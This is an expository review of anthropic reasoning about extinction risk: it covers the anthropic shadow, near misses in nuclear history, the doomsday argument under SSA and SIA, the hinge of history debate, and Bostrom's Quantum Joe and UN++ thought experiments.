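*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the total risk of extinction from natural causes, including unidentified ones. If the annual extinction rate is constant at μ, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). For 200,000 years, this is 99.8% if the rate is one in 100 million, but about one in a million if the rate is 6.9 in 100,000 (roughly one in 14,000). Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about a million to one.

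As with nuclear war, the record is much weaker evidence about low rates. It favours a rate of one in 100 million a year over one in a million by only about 1.2 to 1. A longer record excludes lower rates. Over the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed, the rate that survival disfavours by a million to one falls to about one in 140,000 a year.

After 200,000 years of human survival, a person would consider annual extinction rates of one in 14,000 and one in 100 million equally probable only if their prior had favoured the first by a million to one.

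Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that the record might mislead because people need time to develop the ability to study it. They tested this by adding a step, such as the invention of language or science, that humans must complete before they can study their past. If this step has a constant yearly chance of happening, however small, the limit rises only from 6.9 to about 8.3 in 100,000.

The limit changes so little because a high extinction rate would leave time only for unusually fast development. If species like ours typically lasted 1,000 years, the few that learned to study their past would usually do so after about 1,000 years, not 200,000. Humanity's long survival would be uninformative about the extinction rate only if reaching this stage nearly always took close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared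 in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas agrees with their first estimate but considers the correction unnecessary. It asks how probable 200,000 years of survival is, given that people survived long enough to study the past. But surviving that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The probability of the full evidence is

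(probability of learning to study the past within 200,000 years, given survival) × e^(−μt)

The first factor does not depend on the extinction rate. The likelihood ratio is therefore still a million to one, even if the step always takes exactly 200,000 years.

Other species provide a separate check on whether humans were simply lucky. Ćirković and colleagues cite a theory that the Toba eruption reduced the human population to about 1,000. If the eruption nearly wiped out humans, it should also have harmed many of our close relatives. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that most great apes show no fall in population around that time, except possibly eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. Archaeologists have also found that people in South Africa thrived through the eruption.

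### Using the Earth's age to estimate cosmic risks

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence unaffected by the anthropic shadow. For most cosmic disasters, they could use observations of other planets and stars. If collapses into black holes were common, for example, astronomers would not see so many very old stars. But this method does not work for vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Nobody could see it coming, because its light would arrive at the same time as the destruction.

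Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached their part of space. The Earth formed quite late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Let τ be the average time between such catastrophes in a given place. For each value of τ, they calculated when observers' planets would have formed by multiplying an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t by e^(−t/τ), the probability that the region had survived until then. They did not need to know how long observers take to evolve, because in their model this delay affects planets of every age equally.

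If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, the probability that observers would find themselves on a planet that formed as late as the Earth did would be below 5%. The corresponding limits for probabilities of 1% and 0.1% are 1.6 and 1.1 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that a natural catastrophe of this kind happens at most about once in a billion years.

Thomas objects that the calculation assumes that observers exist and considers only when their planet formed. The survival of our part of space for 13.7 billion years is also evidence. The probability of surviving that long is e^(−13.7/τ), which is below 5% if τ is less than about 4.5 billion years. This simple calculation therefore gives a stronger limit than the one designed to avoid the shadow.

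### Arguments for the shadow

A simple defence of the anthropic shadow is that our existence can never be evidence, because we could not have observed anything else. Toby Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, challenges this with a thought experiment about two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were not evidence, the player would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But players who always keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who always switch survive both only about one time in 1,000.

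In the comments, Jonas Moss defended the view that people must treat their own existence as given. He later accepted that doing this when estimating the danger, but not when deciding what to do next, was incoherent.

Crisford found a stronger defence, which assumes that there are many inhabited planets and that the reference class includes only observers at the same point in their planet's history. With enough planets, some people will reach that point even if catastrophes are common. Their existence is then almost certain on either hypothesis, so the first row of the eruption table no longer favours a low rate. The second row still applies, so the shadow returns. This is the same exception under SSA that allowed failures to count against the collider when many planets ran the experiment.

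Such a narrow reference class is hard to justify. It is unclear how to identify the "same point" in the histories of different planets, since one could count from the formation of the planet, the origin of life or the invention of language. If the class also includes people who lived earlier, survival is again evidence for a low catastrophe rate, although SSA may then favour a short future for other reasons. Under SIA the shadow disappears, because a lower rate leaves more observers.

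A small example shows how unusual the required assumption is. Suppose history has at most two periods, with one person in each, and the risk of extinction between them is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. You learn that you are the second person. If the reference class includes everyone, SSA and SIA both lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. To keep it at 50%, you would have to choose the second period before considering which world you might be in, as if someone were bound to be alive then.

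Some readers of Thomas's paper asked how his view fits with the usual explanation of why the Earth is suitable for life, which is that observers can find themselves only on planets where they can live. That explanation concerns how common such planets are. A long history without a fatal eruption can still be evidence that the Earth has few large eruptions, even if it reveals little about a typical planet.

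On another reply, people can reach the right decisions without changing any probabilities. Suppose a person still thinks that high and low catastrophe rates are equally likely, but people like them survive in ten times as many worlds if the rate is low. A policy that works well at the low rate would then benefit ten times as many worlds as one that works well at the high rate. Someone who wanted to do as much good as possible would therefore often act as if survival had made the low rate more probable.

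In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) defends a limited version of the anthropic shadow. He accepts that the self-indication assumption (SIA) is a strong argument against extreme cases, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years, but argues that dangerous planets may be so numerous that they still contain most observers. In his example, 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving, and ten others are certain to survive. Observers then remain on about 100 of the dangerous planets and all ten safe ones.

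An observer should therefore think a dangerous planet ten times as likely as a safe one. The odds were 1,000 to 1 before taking survival into account, so survival has reduced them by a factor of 100, as Bayes's theorem requires. The example shows that a strong prior can outweigh the evidence from survival even when that evidence is informative.

Turchin's main concern is what he calls *anthropic fragility*. If people have survived only by luck, a catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small human action could trigger it. He suggests that rising greenhouse gas emissions could push the climate past an unknown threshold. The possibility deserves attention, but survival is evidence that such a catastrophe was not overdue. The danger of human actions depends more on whether they create conditions that have never occurred before.

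Even with a strong anthropic shadow, natural disasters of this kind would be unlikely on human timescales. Turchin considers a natural process that has an even chance of sterilising a planet every 100 million years. Under that process, the Earth would have had only about a one in 35 trillion chance of lasting 4.5 billion years, but it would still have an even chance of lasting another 100 million.

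The shadow would also have little effect on estimates of the risk of nuclear war because, as Turchin notes, such a war would probably leave survivors. If the true annual risk were 1% and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a war (both invented figures), the formula from *Anthropic Shadow* would give an estimate only about 10% below the true risk. That error is far smaller than the uncertainty from having just 80 years of data.

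### Near misses

The record also contains years in which a nuclear war seemed close. Grilo (2024), in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, considers a run of 20 dangerous years without a catastrophe. If each year had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all 20 would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If the chance was 5%, the probability would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Such a run would therefore favour the lower chance by about 375,000 to 1.

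Surviving a long series of apparent near misses is evidence that most of them carried a low risk of catastrophe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. Surviving one crisis is only weak evidence against this estimate, because avoiding war is only about 1.4 times as likely if the chance of war is 5% as it is if the chance is one in three. But if there had been 20 crises, each with a one in three chance of war, the probability of avoiding war in all of them would have been about one in 3,300.

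Near misses also show that dangerous years are common, which can raise the overall risk. The annual risk is the probability of a dangerous year multiplied by the probability that a dangerous year ends in catastrophe. Grilo estimates both by first treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, as Barrett and colleagues did in their model of war by mistake. After T years with N dangerous ones and no catastrophe, the estimates are (N + 1)/(T + 2) for the first probability and 1/(N + 2) for the second. The table applies them to 80 years.

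| Dangerous years | Chance that next year is dangerous | Chance of catastrophe in a dangerous year | Chance of catastrophe next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 26% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 80 | 99% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Compared with a record that has no near misses, a record with twenty makes each dangerous year look much safer but roughly doubles the estimated risk of catastrophe next year. Further near misses barely change that estimate.

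These results depend on the priors. Someone already sure that a dangerous year had a 10% chance of ending in war would react more strongly to learning how common such years were. Their estimate of the annual risk would rise from 0.1% to 2.5% if they learned that one year in four was dangerous, rather than one in 100. Someone who already knew how often dangerous years occurred would instead lower their estimate after each one that passed safely.

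Analysts must also decide what counts as a near miss. The false alarms described earlier ranged from routine conferences about a single sensor to an apparent attack by thousands of missiles. If an analyst counts more years with only minor incidents as dangerous, N rises and the estimated danger of each dangerous year falls, though the number of years without war stays the same.

### Risks from new technology

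Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are not evidence that a recently invented weapon is safe. Humans were equally likely to survive until 1945 however dangerous nuclear weapons are, so their survival up to then has a likelihood ratio of 1. The limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history.

New technology can also increase an old risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of a natural disease that travels faster because of modern transport. Anyone who claims that such a disease has a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must explain why the risk is now at least 14 times the cautious limit for all natural causes combined.

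The risk of extinction from nuclear war could exceed that limit even if such a war would almost never kill everyone. If the chance of war in 1962 was at the lower end of Kennedy's range, and one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was about one in 3,000, more than four times the cautious limit on the annual natural risk.

Particle accelerators are a partial exception because nature produces similar collisions. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. On that assumption, their limit of one catastrophe in a billion years means that the annual risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion. Ćirković and colleagues agree that the long natural record is seldom informative about other hazards that humans create.

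For most new technologies, the useful record goes back only as far as the technology itself. Ten safe years favour an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about 1.1 to 1, and over one of 10% by less than 3 to 1. These ratios also assume that the risk stays constant. A technology with an annual risk of 0.1% for 79 years and 10% in the eightieth would still have an 83% chance of producing 80 years without a catastrophe.

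## Being born early, or at an important time

### The doomsday argument

Roughly 60 billion people were born before you. If humanity dies out within a few centuries, your birth falls around the middle of all human births, whereas if it lasts for millions of years, yours is among the very first. In the *doomsday argument*, the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie concluded from this that early extinction is more probable than it otherwise seems. According to *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, Carter never published on the subject, and Leslie worked from rumours about Carter's version.

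*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) gives a simple version of the doomsday argument with two possible totals for the number of humans who ever live. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you are equally likely to have any rank in the order of births.

| Total number of humans | Prior | Probability of being number 60 billion | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 5% | 1 in 100 billion | about 98% |
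| 100 trillion | 95% | 1 in 100 trillion | about 2% |

Your rank is extremely improbable under either hypothesis, but it is 1,000 times more likely under the one with the smaller total. That turns odds of 19 to 1 against early extinction into odds of about 53 to 1 in favour. A prior for early extinction of only about 0.1% would have been enough to give even odds.

The probability of being human number 60 billion under each hypothesis comes from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), so the argument is only as good as that assumption. This probability can't be measured the way engineers measure how often a radar fails, because no physical process assigned people to centuries at random.

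The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used similar reasoning about time, and his version is easier to check. If you observe something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% probability that its remaining life is between 1/39 of its past life and 39 times as long. For a species 200,000 years old, this gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) tested the rule on Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. For shows that had just opened, the rule gave a 97.5% probability of closing within 156 days, but 78% of them did.

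Olum also considers a radioactive nucleus that someone finds in a laboratory. Its age is no guide to how much longer it will last. Gott's reasoning fails here because it leaves out the fact that long-lived nuclei are more likely to be around when someone looks. Including that fact exactly cancels the supposed evidence from the nucleus's age. The doomsday argument may leave out a similar fact, although the nuclei all exist, while at most one of the two human histories does.

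### Giving weight to possible people

The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies the prior probability of each total by the number of people, N. The larger total contains 1,000 times as many people, so SIA raises its odds from 19:1 to 19,000:1 before you consider your rank. Learning your rank divides these odds by 1,000 and brings them back to 19:1, so the probability of early extinction remains 5%. Dennis Dieks first made this reply, and Olum shows that the cancellation is exact for any totals, because the probability of having a particular rank is 1/N.

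Olum defends SIA with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. With SSA alone, your probability for heads starts at 50% and rises to 99%. With SIA as well, it starts at 1% and rises to 50%.

To decide between them, Olum replaces God with an experimenter who has a large pool of volunteers. If she picks people at random, being picked favours tails by 100 to 1, and a low room number cancels this. If she promised in advance to include you, being picked is not evidence, and a low room number favours heads. Olum thinks our existence resembles the random selection, because the promise singles out you and at most nine others, whereas everyone in God's rooms can reason in the same way. A defender of SSA could object that there was never a pool of possible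 people waiting to be selected.

Olum has another argument that needs no pool. Suppose tails would produce ten billion people and heads would produce some smaller number, N. If N is zero, your existence proves that the coin landed tails. If N is one, then under SSA alone, heads has a probability of 50% before you look at your room number. It is odd that adding one person to the heads outcome should change the probability so much. With SIA, the probability of heads falls smoothly to zero as N does.

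Bostrom's main objection to SIA is the story of the *Presumptuous Philosopher*. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two equally well-supported ones. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the more populous theory a trillion times as likely.

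Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally probable beforehand. But he suggests that theories may deserve lower priors in proportion to the size of the universe they describe. Otherwise a crank could claim that every planet has 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes", and the number of observers would outweigh any ordinary doubt. He compares this to a stranger who asks for a dollar and promises to return ten million tomorrow. Someone who refuses in order to maximise their expected money must think the stranger has less than a one in ten million chance of keeping the promise.

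Olum has to limit this solution, a penalty proportional to size, to theories of the universe and not extend it to estimates of whether humanity will survive nuclear war. Applying the penalty to the two human totals as well would divide the odds of the larger one by 1,000 and bring back the doomsday argument.

### What "I am here now" already includes

Mogensen thinks the Presumptuous Philosopher has overlooked some evidence. She knows that she is here now and that, on either theory, exactly one observer occupies this place and time. By SSA, she was a trillion times less likely to be at this spot if the more populous theory is true. That cancels the effect of SIA and leaves the two theories equally likely. Mogensen developed this reply from an earlier one by Bradley Monton, who used the number of observers in a region of space.

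It seems to revive the doomsday argument. If "I am here now" has already cancelled SIA, nothing offsets the evidence from your birth rank. Mogensen answers that your rank is not further evidence. If someone occupies your place and time whichever total is correct, you must have been born before all the people who exist only if the total is larger. This is true of everyone if there are 100 billion humans, and of one person in 1,000 if there are 100 trillion. These proportions already give the full likelihood ratio of 1,000, and learning your exact rank doesn't change it. Similarly, if you already know that a witness described a mugger's jumper as blue, you learn nothing more from being told that the witness said either that it was blue or that the mugger was a green elephant.

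Mogensen's reply still needs SIA, because it prevents only the second shift towards extinction. Someone who accepts SSA and rejects SIA should already have raised their probability of extinction from 5% to 98% on considering "I am here now", before thinking about birth ranks.

His treatment of the philosopher can also be disputed. She can identify her spot only by being in it, and a universe with a trillion times as many observers may contain a trillion times as many who could say the same things about themselves. Bostrom disagreed with Hacking, Dowe and White about whether an observer in her position may treat her spot as fixed in advance, when they debated whether life evolved on "this" planet or on "our" planet.

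### Which observers to count

Bostrom does not accept the doomsday argument either, although he rejects SIA. He holds that SSA is reliable only when its results do not depend much on the choice of reference class. The doomsday argument's result depends too much on that choice. If your reference class contains only the first 100 billion humans, your rank is equally probable on both totals and the shift disappears.

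Olum gives a strange example of this dependence. Suppose that ten humans are created if a coin lands heads, and the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees are created if it lands tails. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. With SSA alone, heads is 99% likely if chimpanzees belong in your reference class and 50% likely if they do not. To work out the probability, you would need to know how intelligent chimpanzees are, even though you already know that you are not one. If you add SIA and use the same class for both assumptions, heads is 50% likely either way.

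Mogensen does not find Bostrom's objection very strong, because the choice of a reference class affects all reasoning from frequencies. A doctor who estimates a patient's risk from other patients must decide which patients to include. This shows that some choices must be legitimate, but someone estimating the total number of humans can't check their choice against later cases, as a doctor can with later patients.

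Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, argues that having several reference classes is harmless. He imagines ranking people by how far south they were born. Your rank among Europeans is a reasonable guide to the number of Europeans born further north, and your rank in your own country is a guide to the number there. But it is a mistake to choose a boundary because it is close to you. For example, few people have been born since nuclear weapons were invented, but this doesn't imply that few remain to be born. This is a good rule against choosing a starting point after the fact, but it doesn't settle whether very different descendants belong in the class, and the size of the shift depends on that.

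### Many civilisations

If there are many civilisations in the universe, SSA applies to all their members together. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, suppose that some civilisations die out early and others grow R times as large. You are R times as likely to be in a given large civilisation as in a given small one, but only 1/R of the large civilisation's members are early. The two effects cancel, so the probability that our civilisation will survive is the fraction of civilisations that do.

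That fraction is unknown, and being early is evidence that it is low. If a fraction f of civilisations become large, the probability that a random observer is as early as we are is

1 / (1 + f(R − 1))

Gerig and colleagues first treat every value of f from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which makes the prior probability of survival 50%. After taking our early position into account, it is

1/ln R − 1/(R − 1)

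where ln is the natural logarithm. If R is a million, this is about 7%. The traditional doomsday argument would lower the same 50% to about one in a million. The new result is milder because very low values of f start with little probability. Being early favours a survival rate near 0.1% over one near 1% by about ten to one, but there is also a tenth as much prior probability around the lower figure.

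The same formula can describe uncertainty about the true chance of early extinction. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* uses it to reconstruct what Carter would have said, because his published work compares theories rather than individual events. With R at 1,000 and the uniform prior, the probability of early extinction rises from 50% to about 86%. Other priors with the same average give results from 66% to 97%. If you were certain that the chance was 50%, learning your rank would leave it at 50%.

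The choice of prior can also restore the pessimistic conclusion. Gerig and colleagues consider several independent threats, each with its own unknown survival rate and a uniform prior. If R is a million, their formula lowers the probability of survival from 25% to about 1% with two threats, and from 3% to about 0.02% with five. In another version, half of all civilisations survive each threat, but the number of threats is unknown and averages three. If the prior gives enough weight to very large numbers of threats, the probability of survival falls from 40% to about four in a million when R is a billion. If the prior gives large numbers much less weight, the probability starts at a similar level but falls only to about 2%.

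These results also assume that different civilisations can have different fates. If they must all survive or all die out, f can only be 1 or 0, and the traditional result returns. Accepting SIA would remove the shift in every version. Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about SIA, and they examine what follows without it.

Simpson, by contrast, claims that his forecast holds with or without SIA. He compares civilisations to urns of numbered balls, which are all poured into one large urn. If you draw ball number r, it must have come from an urn with at least r balls, and such a draw is more likely if few urns hold vastly more than r. He assumes that the sizes of civilisations follow a *Pareto distribution*, which is often used to model city populations, and gives equal weight to every order of magnitude for the minimum size. The probability that humanity's total will exceed N is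 then r/N.

If r is 100 billion, there is an even chance that total births will reach 200 billion, which would take about 700 years at the current birth rate. The chance that they will exceed 100 trillion is 0.1%. Simpson estimates a 13% chance that humans will die out by 2100, or about 0.2% a year.

The claim about SIA depends on his assumption that the total number of observers in the universe is fixed, however large civilisations tend to be. If civilisations are small, there must then be more of them, so SIA does not favour large ones. If the number of civilisations is fixed instead, larger civilisations mean more observers, and SIA adds a factor that exactly cancels the preference for small civilisations. We cannot tell from a person's rank which quantity to hold fixed.

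### Being among the most important people

Mogensen's second argument uses importance instead of birth rank. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humans can destroy themselves but have not yet spread to other planets. If humans survive it, the risk of extinction may become very low for millions of years. Those alive now would then have unusual power over whether later generations exist.

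Mogensen measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, for better or worse, that any action open to them would make to the total value of history. Someone who could have reduced the risk of extinction therefore counts as important even if they did nothing.

Suppose that 10 billion people live during the time of perils and that nobody else is as important. They are 10% of all humans if the total is 100 billion, but only 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. Under SSA, being one of them is again 1,000 times more likely if the total is smaller, and the probability of early extinction rises from 5% to about 98%. Harris's *Summary*, a short account of the paper, shows that the exact figures matter little. If early extinction meant a total of 200 billion humans, the probability would still rise to about 96%.

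Mogensen argues that SIA can't cancel this shift. He counts your location and your importance as two pieces of evidence for extinction. SIA favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1, but that factor has already cancelled the evidence from your location, so using it again would be double counting. In principle, someone who learned of their importance first could use SIA to cancel that evidence instead, but their location would then favour extinction. Mogensen doubts anyone could realistically learn the two facts in that order.

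However, the two pieces of evidence overlap. In his example, all the important people are among the first 100 billion humans. If you already know that you are one of those 100 billion, the probability that you are important is 10% whichever total is correct, so learning that you are important has a likelihood ratio of 1.

| Step | Odds in favour of the larger total, Mogensen's calculation | The same odds, allowing for the overlap |
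|---|---|---|
| Before considering your position | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| After applying SIA | 19,000 to 1 | 19,000 to 1 |
| After "I am here now" | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| After learning that you are important | about 1 to 53 | 19 to 1 |

Mogensen accepts that "I am here now" already shows that you are among the first 100 billion. He is right that this does not tell you whether you are important. But importance could favour extinction only if, given that you already know you are early, it were less probable on the larger total. In his example it isn't, so importance is redundant for the same reason that birth rank is.

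The argument regains some force if the important period might come late. As an invented example, suppose that if humanity has a long future, the important people are equally likely to be those alive now or 10 billion people scattered at random through history. After the updates from SIA and from your location cancel, learning that you are important raises the probability of early extinction from 5% to about 9.5%, a much smaller increase than the one to 98%.

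### Ways to avoid the conclusion

Mogensen considers whether some other change in our beliefs would make our importance less surprising. It hardly helps to suppose that the risk of extinction will never fall, so that people in every era face the same danger. If the risk stayed at 15% a century, humanity would have a more than 50% chance of dying out within 450 years and a more than 99% chance within 3,000.

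The risk of extinction might instead fall for a very long time and rise again near the end, when the stars stop shining in about 10¹⁴ years. Our level of danger could then be close to the average for all people, but we would still be unusually important, because preventing extinction now would save far more future lives than preventing it near the end.

Mogensen leans towards the view that we have much less influence than we suppose, though he is unsure of it. The time of perils may be real, but one person's actions may make little difference to it because large institutions and complicated events are involved. He compares us to a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid approach. People with so little power would not be unusually important, even if they lived in a decisive era. He is also unsure whether work to prevent extinction would remain a high priority if this view is right.

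The table shows how the evidence can mainly raise the probability that such a doubt is correct, rather than the probability of a catastrophe. It uses Mogensen's original likelihoods, without the correction for overlap. The other figures are invented. The prior probability that our influence is negligible is set at 10%, and in that case one person in ten wrongly seems important, however long humanity lasts.

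| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of seeming to be this important | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction, real influence | 4.5% | 10% | about 31% |
| Long future, real influence | 85.5% | 0.01% | about 0.6% |
| Early extinction, negligible influence | 0.5% | 10% | about 3% |
| Long future, negligible influence | 9.5% | 10% | about 65% |

The probability of early extinction rises to about 34% instead of 98%, while the probability that we have negligible influence rises from 10% to about 69%. Our apparent importance makes it very unlikely that we both matter so much and have a long future. Most of the probability lost by that combination goes to the hypothesis that we have misjudged our own position. A description of ourselves may be wrong if it would make an outcome very surprising.

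### Whether this is the most influential time

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, uses similar reasoning to argue against the claim that we are among the most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He defines influence as how much expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing it. If he is right, altruists who care about the distant future may do better to save their money for a more influential time, since at a 5% return it would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

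If 100 trillion people are still to come, SSA gives a prior of one in 100 million for being among the million most influential. With a trillion trillion people, the prior is one in a million trillion. SIA does not change these figures, because it affects how likely each possible world is, not your position within it. Raising one in 100 million to 10% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill compares this with a ratio of about 3 for a clinical trial result just at the usual threshold for significance.

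He also calls the claim "fishy". If a pack of cards comes out in perfect order, it is much more likely that nobody shuffled it than that a shuffle produced that order. Similarly, bad reasoning would easily produce an argument that we live at the most influential time. People notice the importance of events around them more than that of past or future events. In ancient China, the philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals, calling the time "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

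In an earlier blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill estimates b, the probability of seeming to live at the most influential time when you do not. If people in one of the last hundred centuries had equally impressive evidence, b is about 1%. The likelihood ratio is then at most 100, which would raise a prior of one in 100,000 only to about one in 1,000. He thinks 1% is too low, since the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the world wars might all have looked decisive at the time.

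Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill addresses a different claim. People who say that this time is decisive usually mean that humanity may not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that humanity will have a vast future. If that future were certain, preventing extinction would not be urgent.

Without this assumption, the prior is much higher. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, which can be much larger than 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10% chance that the current 7.7 billion people are the last, that possibility alone contributes about one in 77,000 to the prior. This is 13 orders of magnitude more than one in a million trillion.

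That correction is right for the broader claim, but the extra probability comes from futures in which almost nobody follows us. It does not make us more likely to be the most influential people in a long history. MacAskill had already added a note to his post in 2020, saying that 1/n was the prior conditional on civilisation lasting n centuries, and that he was considering the combination of great influence and an enormous future. That combination can have a low prior even if the risk of extinction is high.

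A better objection to MacAskill's prior is that influence may depend on when people live. A period that decides whether later generations exist must come before them, and we know that we are early. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the million most influential people are all among the first 100 billion, and that each of those 100 billion is equally likely to be one of them. Someone who knew they were among the first 100 billion would then have a prior of one in a million of being that influential, rather than one in 100 million. The 10% is invented, but any substantial figure would raise the prior a great deal. They would still need strong evidence to conclude that they are probably among the million most influential.

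MacAskill's other argument is that people have become more influential as knowledge has grown. He thinks an educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future should have passed resources on to us, because people then knew so little about science, ethics and the dangers ahead. If knowledge keeps growing, people after us should be more influential still.

Mogensen finds the trend doubtful. The argument implies that we are more influential than everyone before us, and SSA makes that improbable too. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential so far is at most one in 100,000. What counts as investment is also unclear. MacAskill includes time spent increasing the number of altruists, but apparently not other efforts to change a society's values, although both work through later people. And the trend gives no reason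 to wait if investment has become more effective at the same rate as direct spending, since a person deciding whether to spend or save needs to compare the two.

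## Chance events that decide how many people will live

The doomsday argument's prior for early extinction is a matter of judgement. If a physical event with a known chance decides how many people there will be, that chance can serve as the prior, and we can compare the self-sampling assumption (SSA) directly with physics. Bostrom (2001) describes two such cases in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*.

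### Quantum Joe

Joe is an amateur scientist who has discovered that he is the only observer in the universe so far. He builds a quantum device that will display one digit from 0 to 9, each with a 1/10 chance. Any digit except zero will start a machine that makes 10,000 copies of Joe. A zero will destroy the machine, and since Joe has no materials left to reproduce in any other way, he will then be the only observer who ever lives.

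In this story the catastrophe is a zero, and its prior is its chance, 10%. Joe's evidence is that he is the first observer. If he is the only one, he is certain to be first, so a is 1. If there will be 10,001 observers, SSA tells him to reason as if he were a random one of them, so b is 1/10,001. The posterior odds of a zero are

1/9 × 10,001 ≈ 1,111

which is a probability of about 99.9%. Joe should therefore be almost certain of a zero before he switches the device on, although he knows that its chance is 10%.

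### The world government and the gamma-ray bursts

The other case is one that people might conceivably carry out. In 2100, an all-powerful and very stable world government, UN++, learns that violent gamma-ray bursts from space may soon damage human settlements. Each burst has a 90% chance of happening. UN++ resolves that if a burst happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by some large factor.

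Bostrom does not specify how many times larger the total population will be if a burst happens. Suppose it will be 1,000 times larger and only one burst is possible. Before people alive in 2100 consider their birth ranks, the odds of a burst are 9 to 1. Under SSA, the larger population would make those birth ranks 1,000 times less probable if the burst happens. The odds therefore fall to 9 to 1,000, a probability below 1%.

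UN++ could make a longer list of possible bursts. If it listed ten, and each would multiply the population by another 1,000, the chance that none happens would be one in ten billion, but SSA raises it to about 91%. UN++ would have to be able to multiply the population by 10³⁰ if all ten happened, and Bostrom doubts that a plan with a long list would be feasible.

These results conflict with the Principal Principle, the rule that credence should normally equal known chance. A radar signal is evidence of an attack because attacks cause signals, but these cases have no such causal link. Joe being first neither affects the digit nor results from it, and a population policy on Earth does not influence distant stars.

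### Whether the plan would give anyone a strange power

Bostrom examines the worry that UN++ could prevent gamma-ray bursts by passing a resolution, using another story in which Adam and Eve are the only people. They firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, and having a child would lead to billions of descendants. The ordinary probability of such a deer is one in 10,000, but SSA makes Adam almost certain that one will come, so he can rest instead of hunting.

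Bostrom replies that Adam has good reason to expect a deer, but that this does not mean one would come. An outside observer who knew the same facts about the world, but was not in Adam's reference class, would still put the probability at one in 10,000. Bostrom uses David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals to work out what would have happened if Adam had formed the intention. Under this theory, we imagine a world with the same laws of nature and the same history up to that moment. The deer in that world are where they were in ours, so almost certainly none limps past and Adam's expectation, though rational, is wrong.

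Adopting the UN++ plan would indicate that no burst was coming, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it. Even if we can set up UN++, and would then have reason to expect no bursts, it doesn't follow that we can prevent them.

This is a good answer to the charge of backward causation or psychic power, but the strange credence remains and could affect what people do. Bostrom notes that some theories of rational choice take account of what an action indicates as well as what it causes. On those theories, carrying out the plan is rational if a burst would do enough harm. He also points out that SSA makes it extremely improbable that anyone will ever carry out such a plan with a long list. If someone did, either the bursts would mysteriously fail to happen or we would turn out to be among the very first of an enormous number of humans. But it is about as strange for a political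 decision to be improbable for reasons that have nothing to do with politics.

Bostrom also argues that a good rule can mislead people in unusual positions, and Adam's position is very unusual. He compares a dungeon with 100 prisoners, 90 in blue cells and ten in red ones. If every prisoner follows SSA and bets on blue, 90 of them win. This comparison does little to defend SSA in Joe's case. In a thousand separate universes with one Joe each, about 900 Joes would see a digit other than zero, so SSA would mislead about nine in ten people who used it in his position. Correct answers from the copies can't offset these mistakes, because anyone who knows that he is a copy already knows that the digit was not zero.

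### Whether being first is inadmissible evidence

The Principal Principle has an exception for inadmissible evidence, and Bostrom argues that Joe's knowledge of his own position falls under it. He says that chances summarise objective facts about the world, which do not include which person you are. Someone who knows this may need credences that differ from the chances. Joe can therefore accept that a zero has a 10% chance and still be nearly certain of seeing a zero.

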